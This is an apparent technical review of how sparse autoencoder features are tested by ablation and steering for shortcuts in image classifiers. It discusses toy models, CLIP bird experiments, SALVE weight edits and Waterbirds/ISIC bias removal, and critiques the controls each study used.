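Bal explains that the new code converged to different weights. But the jump from 2 matches to 18 is far outside the spread among the three seeds Bal trained earlier, so the degraded SAE's failure rate is weak evidence. The well-trained SAE gave the same count both times, and its silent features were nearly perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999.

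### Opposite variables on one axis

The network has to fit 22 variables into 8 dimensions, so it represents some pairs along the same line in opposite directions. Suppose it represents variable A along a unit vector d and variable B along −d. If A is 0.8 and B is off, then h = 0.8d. The output for A is ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and the output for B is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so both are right. The two variables interfere only when both are on, which happens on one input in 400.

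Now take an SAE feature with decoder direction d:

1. A is on at 0.8. The feature takes the value 0.8. Ablating it moves h to zero, and the output for A drops to zero.
2. B is on at 0.8, so h = −0.8d. The encoder computes −0.8 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Ablating the feature changes nothing.
3. Both are off. The researcher sets the feature to −0.8 by hand. The decoder adds −0.8d, and the output for B rises to 0.8.

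If we ignore sign, the feature matches B exactly as well as it matches A. Ablating the feature has no effect on B, yet steering along its direction controls B's output perfectly.

Both silent matches in the well-trained SAE were of this kind. The directions for variables 1 and 8 were almost opposite (cosine −0.9998), and feature 78 was the best match for both. It was active on every input with variable 1, and ablating it there had a specificity (the ratio of intended to unintended change) of 535. It was never active for variable 8, but forcing it to a negative value raised that variable's output with a specificity of 310. Variables 0 and 5 shared another feature in the same way. In the second run, the degraded SAE had three more such pairs. In all five pairs, ablating the shared feature had no effect on the variable for which it was silent, but steering that variable with it had a specificity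 of at least 143.

The third step requires a negative feature value, which the SAE itself can never produce because of its ReLU. Ordinary amplification would set the feature to a positive value and raise A instead. Bal's first version of the code mistakenly always pushed the feature upwards, and the measured effect for a reversed match was exactly zero. A wrong sign can therefore make both edits fail on a variable that the network certainly uses.

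Bal concludes that the SAE learned one feature for each shared axis. That explanation is incomplete, because something in the SAE must reconstruct B. If a variable is on 5% of the time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a direction of length 1, missing it entirely would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the average squared error. Missing two such variables would add about 0.033, but the total error with k = 4 was about 0.011, so other features must have reconstructed most of the signal from these variables. Perhaps one of those features points along −d, and the matching procedure selected the feature along d instead because it fitted slightly better in the fourth decimal place. In that case, the variable has a working feature, but Bal's procedure tested the wrong one.

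According to *AbsTopK* (2025), when two concepts are natural opposites, an SAE restricted to non-negative values either splits them into two features or loses one of them. The paper proposes allowing negative values and keeping the k features with the largest magnitude. One feature could then be 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and ablating it would work for both.

It is less clear how often this would happen to a real shortcut. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best solution for a single axis, which is one feature if the quantity along it is zero more than half the time and two opposite features otherwise. The shared axes in Bal's network are at zero on about 90% of inputs. In the coloured digits of the earlier sections, every image is red or green, so a colour axis would never be at zero, and the best solution would be separate "red" and "green" features. A property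 that appears in only a few images, such as a marker in the corner, is closer to Bal's case.

### Features that lose the TopK selection

A feature can also be inactive because other features have larger activations. Suppose k = 2 and the encoder computes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for three features. The TopK rule sets the third to zero, even if its decoder direction exactly matches the variable that is on. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a feature can have the right decoder direction and still rarely reach the top k. Ablating the zeroed feature does nothing, because the selected features carry the variable's contribution.

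Bal considers this the main reason for the 17 silent features in the first run, but the evidence is thin. Sixteen of them had cosines below 0.90, and competition isn't needed to explain why a feature that points in a different direction stays off. The second run produced a single candidate, with a cosine of 0.924. It was so close to both thresholds that rounding differences made it count as a silent match on a Windows build of the software but not on a Linux build. The mechanism is possible, but Bal's data give no useful estimate of how common it is. A more specific feature can also become active in place of a general one, which researchers call absorption.

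### A null result in a shortcut test

A researcher might estimate the colour direction in the digit classifier by subtracting the average activation for green digits from the average for red ones. Suppose the researcher then picks the SAE feature best aligned with this direction, ablates it on red digits and sees no change. If the feature was never active on those digits, ablating it removed nothing, so the classifier could still rely on colour for every answer.

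The remedy is to count how often the feature is active on inputs that have the property, which takes one pass through the encoder. This count would have exposed every silent match in Bal's audit before any ablation. It matters most when the researcher chose the feature by its decoder direction. A feature labelled "red" from its top images is active on at least those images, although it may be off on many other red digits.

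Language models show a similar split between what activates a feature and what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Discarding the features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A researcher who picks features by what activates them will therefore often pick poor ones to amplify, though these results don't identify the cause.

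The SAE may also have no feature for the shortcut. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known directions into 100-dimensional activations and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design that picks the largest values across a batch of inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When the frequencies were very uneven, as they are in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although every design explained 71% of the variance.

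Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A shortcut that appears in half the training images therefore has a good chance of getting its own feature, but a scanner mark on one X-ray in a thousand may have none, even when reconstruction is good.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a version of the shortcut test on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin chose a target variable and a spurious one, trained a probe on data in which they always occurred together, ablated the SAE features most associated with the spurious variable, and measured how much of the bias this removed. The comparison covered 35 trained SAEs and one perfect SAE, whose features were the true variables by construction.

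When Chanin ablated 10 features, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE. The rank correlation between an SAE's score and how closely its directions matched the true ones was +0.65 at 10 features, but it ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across variants of the synthetic data. At 50 features or more, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.31 at 50 and −0.64 at 500.

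A likely reason is that the perfect SAE has one feature for the spurious variable, so the other nine ablations remove unrelated variables. When an SAE mixes its variables, each ablation removes a little of every variable, including the spurious one. Whatever the cause, removing a lot of bias is poor evidence that the ablated features represent the shortcut. Chanin used only 9 to 12 pairs of variables in each run, but the toy model allowed a comparison with a perfect SAE, which is impossible with a real classifier.

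### Interpretable features that do nothing

The matched features in Bal's audit failed because they were inactive. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features that were active at the right moments but still had no effect. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic with the operator written first, and a fragment of English with six parts of speech. In each language, more than 99% of the sequences the network generated were valid.

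SAEs on the first of the two transformer blocks found features that fit the grammars closely. One feature in the arithmetic network had a correlation of 0.972 with whether exactly one more expression would complete the sequence. In the English network, the correlations were 0.985 for an adjective feature and 0.999 for an adverb feature.

Menon and colleagues then fixed a feature at a chosen value for every word and let the network continue. If the arithmetic network relied on its "one more" feature, a high value should have made it stop after one expression. In the four examples they give, the correct number of further expressions was 4, 1, 2 and 8, and the network produced that number whether the feature was at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum. They also fixed the adjective feature at 11 values over the same range, which had essentially no effect on the mix of parts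 of speech or on grammaticality. Because they tried both positive and negative values, choosing the wrong sign can't explain the lack of effect.

The arithmetic network must somehow track how many expressions are missing, or it could not complete its sequences correctly. The null result is therefore evidence about the feature, but very weak evidence about whether the network uses the count. The same information probably reached the second block through other features. This is especially plausible for the adjective feature, because its SAE allowed 128 active features for an activation with 128 entries, a limit that did little to force information into a single feature. The arithmetic SAE allowed only 16, so the explanation is less certain for that network.

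Menon and colleagues responded by changing how they trained the SAE. They added a third term to the loss:

```
L_causal = ‖ g(λ l₁ + (1 − λ) l₂) − [λ g(l₁) + (1 − λ) g(l₂)] ‖²
```

Here l₁ and l₂ are the feature values for one word and for the most similar word in the same sequence, g computes the network's output from feature values, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is small when mixing the two words' feature values mixes their outputs in the same proportion.

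The new features had the effects expected from the grammar. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this language, and turning up the adjective features made the network produce more nouns. The verb and adverb features also worked as expected. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted. Menon and colleagues connect this drop to the difficulty of separating correlated properties. But the edit applied to every word, and a noun after every word is ungrammatical, so a working edit should cause part of the drop.

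The method found no such features for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and no interpretable features in the bracket and arithmetic networks. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the new term, which rewards features with a roughly linear effect on the output. What may follow an adjective depends only on the adjective, but what may follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, and the network has to use attention, which is strongly nonlinear, to determine that. An SAE trained this way on a biased classifier might have a useful feature for colour if colour adds to the score, but miss it if the classifier uses colour only when the shape is ambiguous.

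### From toy models to trained networks

Bal also applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. The true concept directions in that model are unknown, so Bal estimated them. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy or beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Because these estimates are rough, Bal lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.50. Even so, only 7 concepts had a match, and for 1 of the 7 the matched feature was never active.

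One case in seven gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the seven were a random sample, a 95% interval would run from 0.4% to 58%. The other six are not clear successes either. Their median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, where a value of 1 means that the intended output moved no more than the others. A single feature was also the nearest match for 8 unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which may be due more to the estimated directions than to the SAE.

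The toy results are strongest as counterexamples. One feature had a cosine of 0.9997 and no ablation effect, which refutes the idea that a near-perfect match guarantees an effect. Bal's rates are weaker evidence because they depend on one small network and shifted drastically when the training code changed.

Larger synthetic datasets can make toy tests of SAEs more realistic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built one with correlated and hierarchical variables and reproduced several known problems of language-model SAEs, including good reconstruction with poor features. Synthetic data is therefore a reasonable guide to how SAEs fail, but it is not evidence about how an image classifier arranges colour and shape in its activations, because that depends on the classifier's training.

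Bal's variables also switch on independently of each other, whereas a shortcut and a label occur together by definition. Two variables can share an axis in opposite directions only if they are rarely on at the same time. Red and green are rarely on together, but nine in ten low digits are red, so red and "low digit" would keep cancelling each other out. Finally, Bal's network depends on every variable it represents, so it cannot contain a variable that is present in the activations but unused, which is the case a researcher testing for shortcuts most needs to recognise.

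## Single-feature edits in ordinary image classifiers

Nobody knows the true concept directions in a trained image classifier, so researchers test a feature's label by checking whether it predicts how the output changes when they edit the feature. They have done this in two sets of experiments, one on birds and one on everyday objects, using networks whose training data contained no planted shortcut.

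### Feather colour in a bird classifier

Stevens and colleagues froze the weights of CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, and trained a linear layer to classify 200 bird species from CLIP's output vector for the whole image. This classifier was right on 79.9% of the validation photographs. They separately trained a 24,576-feature SAE on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of CLIP's 12, using ImageNet photographs.

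A user finds a feature by marking patches of a photograph, such as the wing of a blue jay. The software adds up the feature values over those patches and shows the ImageNet images that most activate the strongest features. Marking the wing turned up a feature whose images showed blue feathers. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed this feature, the predicted label changed from Blue Jay to Clark's Nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They give three more similar cases.

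| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New label | How the new species differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | Blue feathers | Clark's Nutcracker | No blue plumage |
| Tropical Kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray Kingbird | Gray chest instead of yellow |
| Purple Finch | Red feathers | Field Sparrow | Similar wing bands, no red |
| Canada Warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's Warbler | No necklace |

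These label changes are better evidence than a heatmap on the wing, which would fit the colour of the feathers and their shape equally well. If the feature represents blue feathers, removing it should change the label to a similar species without blue feathers. In each case the classifier chose such a species from 199 alternatives.

Part of that resemblance, though, arises because any edit that lowers the top score enough gives the label to the runner-up, which is usually a similar bird. The two kingbirds belong to the same genus, so Gray Kingbird may well have been in second place before the edit, in which case almost any damage to the evidence for Tropical Kingbird would have produced that label. The blue jay example is more convincing because the dataset also contains the Florida jay, which is largely blue. An edit that weakened the evidence for blue jays in general could easily have produced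 the Florida jay label, but one that removed blue should not.

The classifier's 200 scores for the same photograph would better test whether the edit removes blue or only evidence for blue jays. If it removes blue, the scores of other blue species, such as the indigo bunting, should fall relative to similar species of other colours. Otherwise, the bunting's score should hardly change. Stevens and colleagues report the changed labels without this comparison.

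They also don't report how often the edits work across many images. They found their cases by hand with an interactive tool, and four successes are compatible with almost any success rate. If suppressing "blue feathers" changed the label of only one blue jay in twenty, a figure showing that one bird would look the same. Measuring the rate would require counting how many blue jays change label, how many of those become a species without blue, and how often suppressing a random feature of similar size has the same effect.

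People name the features from their impression of a few images. In another CLIP network, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compared the patches where a feature was most active with the patches that an attribution method identified as its causes. Inserting the attributed patches into an image restored the feature's value much better than inserting the most active ones. A feature labelled from highlighted wing patches may therefore depend on another part of the photograph. Checking this requires editing the image itself, which *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines with feature suppression. Automatic scores cannot easily replace a person's judgement. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the established measures of how interpretable a vision SAE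 is do not correlate with one another.

The bird results also come from a single SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* matched features between SAEs that differed only in their random seed, ablated each feature and its match, and compared the effects on the vision network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the SAE's size. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the figures do not transfer directly to CLIP, but a second SAE might well have a "blue feathers" feature that changes different labels when edited.

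### Accuracy over a whole dataset

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the kind of count that the bird cases lack, though not for colour. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the same layer of the same CLIP network. CLIP sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes by comparing each image with text descriptions of the classes. Its accuracy was 68.25% with its own activations and 64.82% with the SAE's reconstructions in their place. With every feature switched off, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

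For each class, Lim and colleagues listed the features that were most often active on its training images. Switching off the top features on a list sharply reduced accuracy. Switching off the same number of random features, or features common to the whole dataset, made little difference until the number was large.

The random control rules out that any edit of this size would impair recognition as much. But Lim and colleagues chose features because they were active on a class, then measured how well the network recognised that class. The result shows that these features carry information about classes, but not whether that information is colour, shape or the network's nearly final prediction.

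### A weight edit and its threshold

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses features even closer to the classifier's output. The main network is a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as church, golf ball, petrol pump and chain saw. The SAE takes as input the same 512 numbers as the final linear layer. It has no ReLU, so its features can be negative as well as positive. For each class, Flovik picks the feature whose average value on that class's images is largest in magnitude and calls it the dominant feature.

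Flovik then changes the weights of the final layer permanently instead of editing activations:

```
w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)
```

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation entry j to class i, cⱼ is entry j of the feature's decoder direction, and α is the strength of the edit. The more strongly a feature's direction involves an entry, the more the edit shrinks the weights on that entry. Replacing the minus sign with a plus enhances the feature.

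Suppressing the dominant church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other nine classes almost unchanged. Enhancing the golf-ball feature kept accuracy on golf balls nearly perfect and also had little effect on the other classes. Flovik also tried an image from outside the dataset that contained both a church and a golf ball. The network labelled it "church", and either edit changed the label to "golf ball". Suppressing the church feature worked just as well in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

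As α grows, accuracy on churches stays level and then drops steeply. To measure how much suppression an image can withstand, Flovik defines a critical threshold, the smallest α at which the class's score, leaving out its constant bias term, reaches zero:

```
z′ᵢ(α) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|) · xⱼ = 0
```

As long as α is too small to reduce any weight to zero, the score falls in a straight line, z′ᵢ(α) = zᵢ − αRᵢ, where zᵢ is the original score and Rᵢ = Σⱼ |cⱼ| wᵢⱼ xⱼ. Setting this to zero gives

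```
α_crit ≈ zᵢ / Rᵢ
```

In the ResNet, this estimate was close to the exact threshold for most images. In the vision transformer, the straight-line condition usually failed, and the estimate was far too low.

Flovik uses the threshold to measure how strongly a class relies on its dominant feature. But the formula does not include the feature's value on the image, so the edit rescales every activation entry that the feature's direction involves, whether or not the feature is active.

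The small digit classifier from earlier has weights (2, 1), and its colour feature has direction (1, 0), so the weight edit shrinks only the first weight, which reaches zero at α = 1. Suppose a green 2 activates a new shape feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) and value 5. The image's activation is then (4, −3) and its score is 5, none of which comes from the colour feature.

| Image | Colour feature | Score | Score after ablating colour | Score after weight edit, α = 1 | Critical threshold |
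|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | None |
| Green 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | None |
| Green 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −3 | 0.625 |
| Red 7 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 0.33 |

Ablation correctly does not change the scores of the two green digits. The weight edit lowers both scores and makes the classifier mislabel the green 2. The thresholds are even more misleading. The red 3 gets 6 of its 10 points from colour, but its score never reaches zero, so it has no threshold. (The approximate formula would give 1.19, which is outside its valid range.) The green 2 gets no points from colour but has a threshold of 0.625. Flovik leaves out images whose score never reaches zero, so a class's median threshold excludes the images most resistant to the edit.

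Because the formula uses an absolute value, the weight edit can also change an entry's influence in the opposite direction from ablation. Suppose a feature with value 1 contributes −0.5 to an activation entry whose total is 1. Ablating the feature raises the entry to 1.5. The weight edit at α = 1 halves the weight, which has the same effect on the score as lowering the entry to 0.5. Flovik chose the absolute value to keep the signs of the learned weights.

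Flovik compared the weight edit with activation steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activation. Steering also reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and spared the other classes, so the result is not specific to the weight edit. But steering shifts the activation by the same amount for every image, even when the feature is inactive, so like the weight edit, it does not measure the feature's natural contribution.

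### Features that restate the class

For the other comparison, Flovik adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to the final layer of the ResNet. This version takes one church photograph, sets the desired church score to −10, and computes the weight change that would produce that score. It uses no SAE or interpreted feature, but it disabled the church class just as well and with just as little effect on the other classes. Switching off a class is therefore no evidence that anyone has found the cue the class depends on.

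Suppose one network recognises churches by their steeples and another by the blue sky behind them. Each network combines its evidence into a direction that represents "church" and passes it to the final layer. An SAE trained on that layer is likely to find this direction in both networks, because it explains much of the difference between images. Suppressing the resulting feature makes both networks fail on churches but not on golf balls, so the result doesn't show whether a network uses the steeple or the sky. The low-digit feature in the coloured digits posed the same problem.

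Flovik also trained ten SAEs from different random seeds. Their features differed, but the suppression curves were nearly identical. This consistency is reassuring about the edit, but it would also be expected if each SAE had found the same ten class directions. How hard a class was to suppress depended more on how the ResNet was trained. Flovik could drive every class to nearly zero in ResNets trained with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only some classes in those trained with batches of 64 to 128.

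Label entropy is one way to spot a feature that duplicates the class label. Lim and colleagues compute it from the images that activate the feature most. For each class c, they take its share p_c of the feature's total activation, then compute −Σ p_c log p_c. With natural logarithms, a feature active on only one class has an entropy of 0, and a feature whose activation is divided equally among ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. A feature for blue feathers should be active on several species, so its entropy should be well above zero.

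Low entropy is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether a feature is a shortcut. If every church in the data stood under a blue sky and nothing else did, a sky feature would also have an entropy of 0. Across all the coloured-digit images, a feature for low digits would have an entropy of 0 and a feature for red would have an entropy of about 0.33. This gap shrinks as the correlation between shortcut and label gets stronger.

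Features shared between classes are more informative. In the Imagenette network, Flovik found one that was often active on churches and on petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and left churches largely unaffected, while enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik's explanation is that the network needs the tower shape to recognize some old, column-shaped pumps but can recognize churches by other cues, such as stained glass. The result suggests that the feature represents a cue rather than the class "church", because suppressing a church feature should have hurt churches most. Comparing accuracy on column-shaped pumps and other pumps would test Flovik's explanation directly.

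Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik attributes this to a spurious negative correlation that the network had learned, which is the closest any of these results comes to a claim about a shortcut. But the weight edit also changes the scores of images without a tower, so the small gain could come from the rescaling. Ablating the feature only where it is active would distinguish the two explanations.

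### Colour as a cause and colour as a shortcut

The feather features of Stevens and colleagues are less likely to be copies of the label, because their SAE was trained on general ImageNet photographs without access to the linear layer that names the species. But layer 11 is late in the network, and CLIP may already represent "blue jay" there as a single property, since people often name the bird in captions. Colour is the better explanation for that photograph because the prediction changed to Clark's Nutcracker. Together, the three colour cases are good evidence that information about plumage colour can decide this classifier's answer on some images, but they don't show how often it does or how much colour matters compared with shape. Flovik's church and golf-ball results provide no evidence about colour, because none of those edits isolated it.

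Plumage is a legitimate cue for identifying birds, so none of this makes colour a shortcut. The bird photographs come with annotations for 312 attributes, including the colours of many body parts (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*).

The changed labels alone could not show that the classifier used a shortcut, because removing either a shortcut or a legitimate cue can make a correct answer wrong on an aligned input. Conflicting inputs would be more informative, but there are hardly any for plumage because nearly every blue jay is blue. The water behind a gull would be a more plausible shortcut, but testing it would require photographs of gulls away from water and of other birds in front of water.

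## Image classifiers with a known shortcut

The Waterbirds dataset includes photographs of the kind missing from the gull example, such as a gull in a forest. It combines birds cut from the Caltech-UCSD bird photographs with pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. Each image is labeled for both bird and background, so accuracy can be measured separately on aligned images and on conflicting ones, such as waterbirds on land. If the classifier uses the background, removing the background features should raise accuracy on the conflicting images but not on the aligned ones.

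### Bandages and backgrounds

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. In ISIC, coloured bandages appear in 50% of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means "benign". The conflicting input for ISIC is a malignant lesion next to a bandage.

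They fine-tuned two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, on each dataset and trained an SAE on the activations that feed the final layer. Then they chose features by correlation:

1. Take a small set of images labelled for both class and shortcut, with equal numbers from each of the four groups.
2. For each feature, compute the Pearson correlation between its value and the presence of the shortcut, coded as 1 or 0.
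3. Set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero.
4. Decode the remaining features and pass the result to the unchanged final layer.

Equal group sizes matter because, in the biased training data, a feature that responds to benign lesions also correlates with bandages. In a balanced sample, half of each class has a bandage, so the same feature has a near-zero correlation with bandages and stays on. A sample from a single class works for the same reason. With labels for benign lesions only, ResNet50 did almost as well on ISIC as with all four groups.

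The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Ahsan and colleagues compared ablation with two methods that retrain on the labelled images. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, and group subsampling (SUBG) trains on groups of equal size.

| Classifier | Labels per group | Unedited | Top 1% ablated | DFR | SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 25 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
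| ResNet50, ISIC | 200 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 25 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 200 | 38.6 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 25 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 200 | 67.9 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.2 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 25 | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 200 | 20.2 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 72.1 |

The ResNet50 result on ISIC fits the prediction closely. Average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, while accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages rose by 41.4 points. The other three groups must therefore have averaged 84.3% before the edit and 85.7% after it, so nearly all of the gain was on the conflicting inputs. That gain is far too large to be noise, since the test set has 100 images per group and 41 points means about 41 more lesions classified correctly. Smaller gaps are less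 reliable. For example, the five-point gap between ablation and DFR for ResNet50 on Waterbirds is a difference of only five photographs.

AlexNet on Waterbirds is the weakest case for ablation. With 25 labels per group, ablation doubled worst-group accuracy but stayed well behind both retraining methods. DFR reached 58.4% by changing only the final layer, so the same activations held enough information for higher accuracy than ablation achieved. Either the ablated features captured only part of the background, or ablating them also removed information about the bird.

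### What ablation adds to reconstruction

Step 4 passes the decoded features to the final layer without adding back the reconstruction error, and this omission alone could remove a shortcut.

Ahsan and colleagues trained their SAEs with a sparsity weight of 0.7. Suppose one feature represents bandages, its decoder direction has length 1 and no other feature overlaps with it. If the bandage contributes an amount *a* along that direction, the SAE does best by choosing the value f that minimises

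```
(a − f)² + 0.7 f
```

The minimum is at *f* = *a* − 0.35, or at zero if *a* is below 0.35. A bandage signal of strength 0.3 would therefore vanish from the reconstruction before any feature was ablated. The classifier would then improve on malignant lesions with bandages, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to the ablated 1%.

The paper reports comparisons only with the original classifier and the retraining methods. It doesn't report results for a reconstruction with every feature left on or for an ablation of random features. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits activations into concepts without an SAE, but it does test a reconstruction from all concepts, alongside the original activation and a reconstruction without the shortcut concepts. On Waterbirds, reconstruction alone left average accuracy about the same, and removing the background concepts improved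 worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

The AlexNet results offer some indirect evidence that the choice of features matters. Going from 25 to 200 labels per group raised AlexNet's worst-group accuracy from 52.8% to 58.9% on ISIC and from 41.2% to 50.3% on Waterbirds. The group labels affect only the ranking of features, not the SAE's training, so reconstruction does not change with the number of labels and cannot alone explain the gains.

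A better ranking is a plausible cause. With 25 labels per group there are 100 images, and about 1% of features unrelated to bandages would have a correlation above 0.23 by chance. A genuine bandage feature can easily score that low. For example, a feature that is active on one in ten bandaged images, perhaps those with a green bandage, and on no others also has a correlation of 0.23. With 800 images that chance threshold falls to about 0.08, well below the feature's correlation.

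For ResNet50 on ISIC, worst-group accuracy stayed between 74.6% and 74.9% regardless of the number of labels. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that particular features encode bandages so clearly that 25 labels per group are enough to find them. They may be right, but accuracy would be just as constant if the reconstruction had removed the bandages and the choice of features hardly mattered. The cause of this improvement, the largest in the table, is therefore less certain than the causes of the others.

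### The plateau up to 70%

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the percentage of features they ablated for ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose steeply at first, then stayed level until they had ablated more than 70% of the features. They interpret the plateau as evidence of a stable separation between the shortcut and the bird. They also consider it a practical advantage because the percentage doesn't need tuning.

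It's hard to believe that 70% of the features represent the background. In a balanced sample, bird features should have almost no correlation with the background. If the ranking keeps the sign of the correlation, bird features fall between water features and land features. Ablating the top 70% would then remove most bird features and leave mainly land features, which should severely reduce a bird classifier's accuracy. If the ranking ignores the sign, bird features come last and more of them remain, but the ablated 70% would still include many features with little connection to the background.

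A simpler explanation is that most of the features contribute little, perhaps because they are almost never active. The final layer also distinguishes only two classes, so a few remaining bird features may be enough. Either way, the plateau would show that the classifier can do without most of the SAE's features, but not that the SAE has separated bird from background.

The steep rise at the start is more informative, but it has the same weakness as the main result, because the reconstruction alone could have removed the shortcut. In that case, accuracy would jump as soon as the SAE was in place and then stay flat as unimportant features were ablated. If accuracy rose and levelled off in the same way when features were ablated in random order, the ranking by correlation would have contributed nothing. Plotting accuracy against the share of total feature activity removed would also show whether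 the features ablated along the plateau were mostly inactive.

### Hair colour, backgrounds and written words in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues did run a random control in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). They used CLIP ViT-B/32 with text descriptions of the classes and no training on the test datasets. In Waterbirds, the task was again to identify the type of bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise gender and the shortcut was blond hair, the reverse of the setup for the blond-hair classifier described earlier.

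They trained SAEs with 49,152 features at each of CLIP's 12 layers and selected every feature whose mean value was higher on images with the shortcut than on images without it, by at least a threshold τ. This mean difference can rank features quite differently from a correlation. For example, suppose a feature has the value 3 on 80% of blond people and 10% of others, and is otherwise zero. In a sample that is half blond, its correlation with blond hair is 0.70 and its mean difference is 2.1. Multiplying all its values by ten would raise the mean difference to 21 but leave the correlation unchanged. Selecting by mean difference therefore favours features with large values, and ablating those features also moves the activation furthest.

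Joseph and colleagues used a biased training split for this comparison, so the selection could include a feature for webbed feet, and ablating that feature would harm the classifier. They dealt with this indirectly, by trying many thresholds on a validation set. Under a strict criterion, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under a relaxed criterion, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%.

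The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy, in percent, across all layers and SAEs.

| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Selected features, strict criterion | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Selected features, relaxed criterion | 86.7 | 36.6 |
| Selected neurons of CLIP itself, relaxed criterion | 80.6 | 22.4 |
| Random features, relaxed criterion | 78.9 | 22.6 |

The strict gains are small. If the worst groups contain 180 people in CelebA and 642 birds in Waterbirds, as the percentages suggest, only 6 more people and 14 more birds were classified correctly. The relaxed gains, 16 people and 91 birds, are more convincing. Both sets of gains are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever of many combinations of layer and SAE did best on the test images. The main results table also pairs the best overall accuracy with the best worst-group accuracy, even when they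 come from different SAEs. At layer 2 on Waterbirds, one SAE reached 72.0% overall but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%, while another raised worst-group accuracy to 24.6% with almost no change overall.

The random control makes it unlikely that reconstruction caused the gains. Some of these SAEs capture only 68–83% of the variance in CLIP's activations, so losing the rest would normally change at least a few labels. Ablating random features usually left accuracy exactly the same, which suggests that Joseph and colleagues kept the reconstruction error.

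The control is weaker as a baseline for the size of the edit. Only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features (about 1%) are active on a typical image patch, so unmatched random features are nearly always at zero and ablating them changes very little.

The best results for blond hair came from layers 7 to 9, and the best results for backgrounds came from layers 2 and 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse properties, such as backgrounds, are easiest to separate in early layers, before CLIP mixes them with other information, while localised properties, such as hair, are easiest to separate in later layers. Two datasets are too few to establish this pattern, but the possibility is a good reason to test several layers before concluding that an SAE has no feature for a shortcut.

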